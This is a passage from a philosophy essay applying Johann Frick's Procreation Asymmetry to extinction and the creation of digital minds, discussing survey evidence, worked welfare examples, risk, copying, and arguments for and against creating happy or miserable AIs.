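Some philosophers defend the Asymmetry mainly because they find it intuitive, so it matters whether other people do. Dean Spears tested this with two groups, of 232 and 186 participants. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who couldn't decide whether to have another. They were then given facts the couple might somehow learn about the child, such as that she would be especially good at sports, and classified each as an ethical reason to have her, an ethical reason not to, or ethically irrelevant. A large majority saw a happy life as a reason to have the child, and only 12.5% of one group and 15.1% of the other gave the answers that fit the Asymmetry.

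Aaron argues that people who accept the Asymmetry could have given the majority's answers. A happy child might bring joy to her family, and some participants might have had religious reasons. The couple might also worry that their next child would be seriously ill, and learning that she would be happy would remove that worry. Or her happiness might make up for bad things in her life without being a reason to create her. Frick's dissertation uses this last distinction to explain how a life's pleasures can cancel its pains, and so to avoid the conclusion that nobody should have children.

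In another study, Spears told participants to assume that everyone else would be equally well off whether or not the couple had the child. This instruction made no difference to the answers, which is some evidence against the explanation about the family's joy, but it doesn't remove worries about the child herself. That study and a similar one asked about lives rated from 0 to 10. By Aaron's reading of the graphs, at most about 47% of participants in either study saw a reason to create even the best life. Such a large difference suggests the answers depend heavily on the wording. The surveys are weak evidence that most people reject the Asymmetry and no evidence that most people accept it.

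### Whether extinction would matter

If we have no reason to create a life just because it would be happy, it might seem not to matter whether humanity dies out. Frick acknowledges in his dissertation that this implication could count as a refutation of the Asymmetry.

Frick can't accept the usual explanation of why extinction would be bad, which is that it would prevent many happy lives. Self-interest and our attachment to particular traditions explain some of our concern, but probably not our concern about asteroids that might hit the Earth in thousands of years. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone alive infertile but also blissfully happy. The drug would more than compensate us for being the last generation, but Glover still thought it would be wrong to let humanity end this way.

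Frick's explanation is that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as languages, cultures and species arguably are. Valuing something this way usually involves wanting it to survive. Each generation therefore has a moral reason to help humanity survive, though this reason gives way if future people's lives would not be worth living.

James Lenman objected that if a species' special traits were a reason for it to last longer, they would also be a reason for it to have more members now. Yet it isn't clear that the number of white rhinos at any one time matters. Frick replies that Lenman wrongly assumes we should promote whatever has final value. We can want Aboriginal culture in Australia to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible.

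A reason to preserve humanity is consistent with the rest of Frick's theory, because it is not a reason to benefit the people who would be born. But it makes it harder for Frick to object that totalism treats people as replaceable, since we would be creating people for the sake of humanity. Frick could reply that these people will matter for their own sake once they exist, but a totalist could say the same.

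A different worry is that the Asymmetry makes extinction *desirable*, because future misery counts against humanity's survival but future happiness doesn't count for it. Mogensen argues in *Do not go gentle* (2021) that this inference misunderstands the sense in which adding good lives is neutral.

Frick's explanation gives us a reason to keep humanity going, but this reason doesn't get stronger in proportion to the number of happy people who would live. Totalists think this number matters enormously, since the future could contain a vast number of people. As Aaron notes in the reply to Spears, our reasons to prevent extinction might be significantly weaker if the Asymmetry is true.

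## What follows for creating digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) cite Frick's dissertation as an example of a view on which we have strong reasons not to create digital minds with enormous negative welfare. They add that, on such views, we should accept large sacrifices by existing humans to avoid creating them. The Asymmetry alone doesn't determine how large a sacrifice would be justified, so this second claim is their inference. It is reasonable, because the reason not to create a miserable mind presumably gets stronger as the misery gets worse, and a digital mind might suffer far more than any human can.

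Totalists would make those sacrifices too, since misery lowers the total. They disagree with Frick about good lives, and this disagreement matters more for digital minds than for children because digital minds could be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need little energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than we do, or feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end all an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating helps it nearly as much. A digital mind could be designed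 without this imbalance.

If totalism is true, a future full of super-beneficiaries would be immensely valuable, and failing to create them could be an existential catastrophe, in the sense of a drastic loss in the value of the future. On Frick's view, the happiness they would have gives us no reason to create them.

Shulman and Bostrom, citing Thomas (2019), describe another asymmetrical view. On this view, we need not fill the future with as much happiness as possible, but we must keep its total well-being above zero. If some future lives will be miserable, we might have to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset them. Frick's theory gives us no reason to do this, because each mind has its own standard of well-being, and one mind's happiness does nothing to meet another's.

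### What a mind is made of

Frick's theory applies to digital minds only if they can matter in the way people do. Under Claim 2, whether they can depends on their properties, and the properties Frick suggests don't require cells or human ancestors. If a mind on a computer had these properties, its misery would count against creating it, just as a child's would.

However, Claim 2 is compatible with the view that only living organisms have moral status. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rules that view out. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experiences and differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist, so a mind would not have lower status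 just because a company manufactured it. Neither principle shows that any computer is conscious.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer can create nobody, create a mind X with a lifetime well-being of −50, +20 or +80, or create a different mind, Y, with +80. Lives above zero are worth living, and for now the choice affects nobody else. The table compares pairs of options and covers only reasons that come from the new mind's well-being.

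| Choice | Totalism | Frick's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody or X at −50 | Reason to create nobody | Reason to create nobody |
| Nobody or X at +20 | Reason to create X | No reason either way |
| Nobody or X at +80 | Stronger reason to create X | No reason either way |
| X at +20 or X at +80 | Reason to choose +80 | Contrastive reason to choose +80; choosing +20 wrongs X |
| X at +20 or Y at +80 | Reason to choose Y | Contrastive reason to choose Y; choosing X wrongs nobody |
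| X at +80 or Y at +80 | Equally good | No reason to prefer either |

The first row assumes that X could only have a miserable life, so that Rule 2 applies.

Suppose that creating X, a digital mind with a welfare of +80, would lower the welfare of existing people by 10. Total welfare would still rise by 70, so a totalist has a reason to create X. On Frick's view, the loss to existing people counts against creating X and X's happiness doesn't count in favor, so the developer should not create X unless she has some other good reason. She might have one if X would help to cure a disease, for example.

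The loss of 10 to other people has a stranger effect if the developer can also create X at +20 without that loss. She has a reason to prefer X at +80 to X at +20, since X would gain 60 and others would lose only 10. She also has a reason to prefer creating nobody to creating X at +80, because of the loss to others. Creating nobody is therefore the only option that faces no objection, even though there would be no objection to creating X at +20 if that were the only way to create X. Frick could soften this result, because on his view the reason to make a happy life happier can weaken as the life gets better, but he can't avoid it when the improvement is large and the loss to others is small. Totalism avoids the difficulty because it favors X at +80.

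### Design choices that change who exists

The example assumes that we can tell X from Y. A different sperm or egg would have meant a different person, but it isn't clear what change would mean a different AI. Benjamin Hause imagines a programmer who can set an AI's parameters to give it a "happy" or a "sad" disposition, and asks whether the choice changes *which* AI will exist.

Hause compares two of Parfit's characters. Clare has to choose between two possible children, while Ruth is already pregnant and can take a painless treatment that would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. If giving an AI a different disposition would make it a different AI, the programmer is like Clare. Hause thinks the programmer then has moral leeway to create AIs with very different levels of well-being, including some with severely flawed lives, as long as their well-being is positive. If it would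 be the same AI either way, the programmer is like Ruth, and giving it a sad disposition does it serious harm. Hause doesn't think that current AIs have any well-being.

Frick's Selection Requirement leaves the programmer less leeway than this. Even if she is like Clare, she has a contrastive reason to create the happier AI, and Frick considers this kind of reason comparable in strength to Ruth's. Identity still affects whether she wrongs anyone, because a sad AI can complain that she made its life worse than it had to be only if that same AI could have been happy. If it has no such complaint, she still acted against a strong reason in creating it.

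Copying raises a harder question. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the same person running in a second place. Frick's view requires an answer, while a totalist who knows how much well-being the copy would add doesn't need one. If the copy is a new person, then on Frick's view its happiness is no reason to make it. If it is the same person, making it could give more good experiences to someone who already exists, which Frick thinks we have reasons to do.

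### Risky creation

A developer may not know in advance whether a mind will be happy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that X has a 90% chance of a life at +80 and a 10% chance of one at −50. Its expected well-being is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 50 = 67. If the developer creates 1,000 such minds with independent risks, she can expect about 900 happy lives and 100 miserable ones. Their expected total well-being is 67,000. Totalism favors creating one such mind and favors creating 1,000 even more.

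It is hard to say what Frick's rules imply here. Rule 2 gives a reason not to create X if a certain condition, q, is out of the developer's power. If q is "X's life is worth living", Rule 2 doesn't apply even if the chance of misery is 99%, because X's misery is not inevitable. If q is "I *ensure* that X's life is worth living", Rule 2 does apply, because the developer can't eliminate the risk. But no parent can eliminate it either, so Rule 2 would also give a reason against having any child.

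Weighing the outcomes by their probabilities leads to the same conclusion. X's possible misery would count for 5 against creating it, and its possible happiness would count for nothing. Any risk of misery, however small, would then be a reason not to create someone.

The third chapter of Frick's dissertation considers whether the Asymmetry leads to anti-natalism, the view that it is generally wrong to have children. Frick uses a tennis match to illustrate how pleasures can cancel pains without being a reason to create anyone. A professional would be embarrassed to lose to an amateur but would get no glory from winning. He is bound to lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse the match if he will win enough points to win it. If he has some other reason to play, such as raising money for charity, he should play.

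Some defenders of the Asymmetry don't think that pleasures always cancel pains. McMahan discusses Christopher Belshaw's view that good things in a life can offset the bad ones only if the individual desires those good things. Belshaw concludes that it is wrong to create even babies who will have good lives. McMahan objects that Belshaw gives no argument for treating goods and evils so differently. Even if Belshaw were right about babies, the argument might not apply to a digital mind that was psychologically mature from the start and wanted the good things ahead of it.

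Frick notes that most people have children because they want a family, not for moral reasons. He then asks whether they may act on that wish despite the risk that the child's whole life will be miserable. His answer depends on whether the child who ends up miserable could have been happy.

Frick calls a genetic condition that makes someone's life not worth living an N-condition if that same person could have existed without it. If the chance of an N-condition is low enough and life without it would be good enough, Frick thinks parents can justify the gamble even to an unlucky child, because it was likely to benefit that same child. A C-condition is one that the person could not have existed without. Frick imagines that for every 999 "happy" sperm there is one "wretched" sperm. The parents can't tell a child who came from the wretched sperm that she had a 99.9% chance of a good life, because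 she could only have had a bad one.

To deal with C-conditions, Frick uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is permissible if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Forbidding procreation would be certain to burden people who want children, and the burden would be heavy, but possible people lose nothing if nobody creates them. Allowing procreation burdens the few children who have C-conditions, and Frick discounts their complaints according to how unlikely they were to exist and suffer. He concludes that nobody could reasonably reject a principle allowing procreation.

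These replies are less reassuring for digital minds. If X's 10% risk comes from events during its training that could have gone differently for X, it resembles an N-condition, and the developer can say that the gamble was likely to benefit X. But one in ten is a hundred times the risk in the sperm example, and Frick doesn't say how low the risk has to be. If a random setting decides which mind will exist, the risk is more like a C-condition, and we have to compare burdens. A company that isn't allowed to launch a product loses much less than a couple who aren't allowed to have children, although other people could lose a lot if the minds would have done important medical research.

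Frick's way of discounting complaints also seems too permissive. Suppose the random setting selects one of a million possible minds, 100,000 of which would be miserable. Each of those had only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, so Frick would discount its complaint almost to nothing. But he would discount each complaint just as much if 900,000 of the minds would be miserable. To distinguish these cases, he would have to discount by the chance that the act produces *a* miserable mind, whichever one it is. That chance is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

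Creating 1,000 minds makes it almost certain that some will be miserable, but it doesn't make misery more likely for any one of them. If we judge the project by what we can justify to each mind separately, as Frick's approach suggests, then a risk that is acceptable for one mind is acceptable for 1,000, even though we should expect about a hundred of them to be miserable. Frick can therefore avoid opposing all creation, but only by adding a contractualist theory of risk to the theory of conditional reasons, and some people will find the result too lenient.

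### Duties after creation

Once X exists, the developer can't change the fact that she created it, so Rule 1 gives her a reason to make its life worth living. She also has the same reasons to benefit X that we have to benefit anyone who exists. If X is happy, these include reasons to keep it running.

Shulman and Bostrom note that companies might often delete "obsolete" digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Suppose a company deletes a mind that would have had 40 more units of wellbeing and replaces it with one that will have 60. For a totalist, this is an improvement of 20. On Frick's principles, the old mind's loss counts against replacing it, but the new mind's wellbeing doesn't count in favor.

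Digital minds could also compete with humans for resources. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as we do and their numbers grow quickly, an equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to survive. If governments instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money would go to the digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind alive for a year. Simple utilitarianism would require us to give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful to them.

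Frick's theory is about when we have reasons to benefit someone, and it doesn't require us always to maximize the sum of benefits. But rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the conflict between our interests and those of digital minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that ethical premises widely accepted by contract theorists and others seem to have radical implications if AI systems with moral standing are numerous and their interests conflict with ours.

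People can avoid these duties by not creating the minds. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey gave this as a reason why people might never create any. It is a good reason on Frick's view, since someone who creates no digital minds has no unfulfilled duties to them. A totalist would have to weigh it against the happiness the minds would have had.

If people create digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom suggest rules that might also be acceptable for humans if we could reproduce as fast as software. Creators might have to set aside enough money in advance to meet a new mind's needs, or share their voting power with any copies they made of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom also favor a compromise over resources. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of them and humans got 0.01%, the outcome would be about 99.99% as good for a totalist as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be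 at least 90% as desirable for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. Frick's view gives us no reason to set aside resources for happy minds that don't exist yet, so someone who accepts it has reason to support this compromise only if such minds will exist anyway, or as a hedge in case Frick is wrong.

### Opposition to creating even happy minds

Some philosophers think it would be wrong to create digital minds even if their lives were worth living. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds Emma, a conscious emulation of a human brain. To make sure her goals are safe for humanity, the company makes her feel fear when she has unwanted thoughts, erases her memories, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and deletes many versions of her.

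Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her, and that this doesn't commit them to thinking that parents wrong their children by having them. OpenMind creates Emma to use her rather than to love her, and can foresee that it will harm her for other people's benefit. Her training lasts for so many subjective years that these harms far exceed those in a typical human life. A company also has no well-being, so creating Emma can't enrich its life the way having a child can enrich a parent's.

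OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that the only realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: if you steal $1,000 from a colleague, you can't justify it by pointing out that you once helped her get a large raise. They add that pleasures given to later versions of Emma can't make up for wrongs to versions the company has already deleted.

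This seems to conflict with Frick's claim that creators don't wrong their offspring if they meet the Threshold and Maximization Requirements. But those requirements concern well-being, and Frick can agree that deceiving or confining Emma once she exists wrongs her in other ways. His defense of parents wouldn't help OpenMind much either, because OpenMind itself inflicts the harm. Seana Shiffrin has argued that having children is morally problematic because it imposes harms on them without their consent, and not to spare them anything worse. Frick responds partly that parents mostly *expose* children to harm rather than impose it, as when they send a child to a school where other children might bully them.

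Lang (2026) uses Shiffrin's argument to defend "anti-AI-natalism", the view that creating sentient AI is impermissible because of the risks to the AI. Lang thinks the argument fails for human children, because parents can reasonably expect their child to endorse having been created, without being deluded. We can't reasonably expect the same of an AI. Frick instead defends parents by arguing that imposing a harm without consent is especially serious when the person could have been asked, and nobody can be asked about their own creation. That is also true of an AI, so on this point Frick has no reason to treat AIs and children differently. Lang's condition is harder for developers to meet. Training an AI to express gratitude wouldn't be enough, because the AI could be deluded about whether its life is good.

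Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, accepts that we may have some obligation to create super-beneficiaries, but argues that stronger considerations outweigh it. Their hardware would need rare metals, which are in limited supply and are extracted in ways that pollute the environment. Creating super-beneficiaries would therefore endanger humanity's survival and eventually their own. Frick doesn't need these considerations to explain why we may leave super-beneficiaries uncreated, since on his view there is no obligation to outweigh. The danger to humans would still count against creating them, but the prospect of their eventually running out of metals would not, if their lives were worth living while they lasted.

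In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) argues that three earlier arguments against creating AI that might be conscious each imply that having children is at best morally problematic. Bradley and Saad try to avoid this implication by listing differences between OpenMind and parents, and Lang by appealing to expected endorsement. Conklin models the argument on one for having fewer children because of climate change, and so already accepts some limits on procreation. Chomanski also argues that even anti-natalists can permit the creation of some conscious AIs. A plausible candidate would be a mind that its designers could reliably protect from suffering, since no parent can do this for a child.
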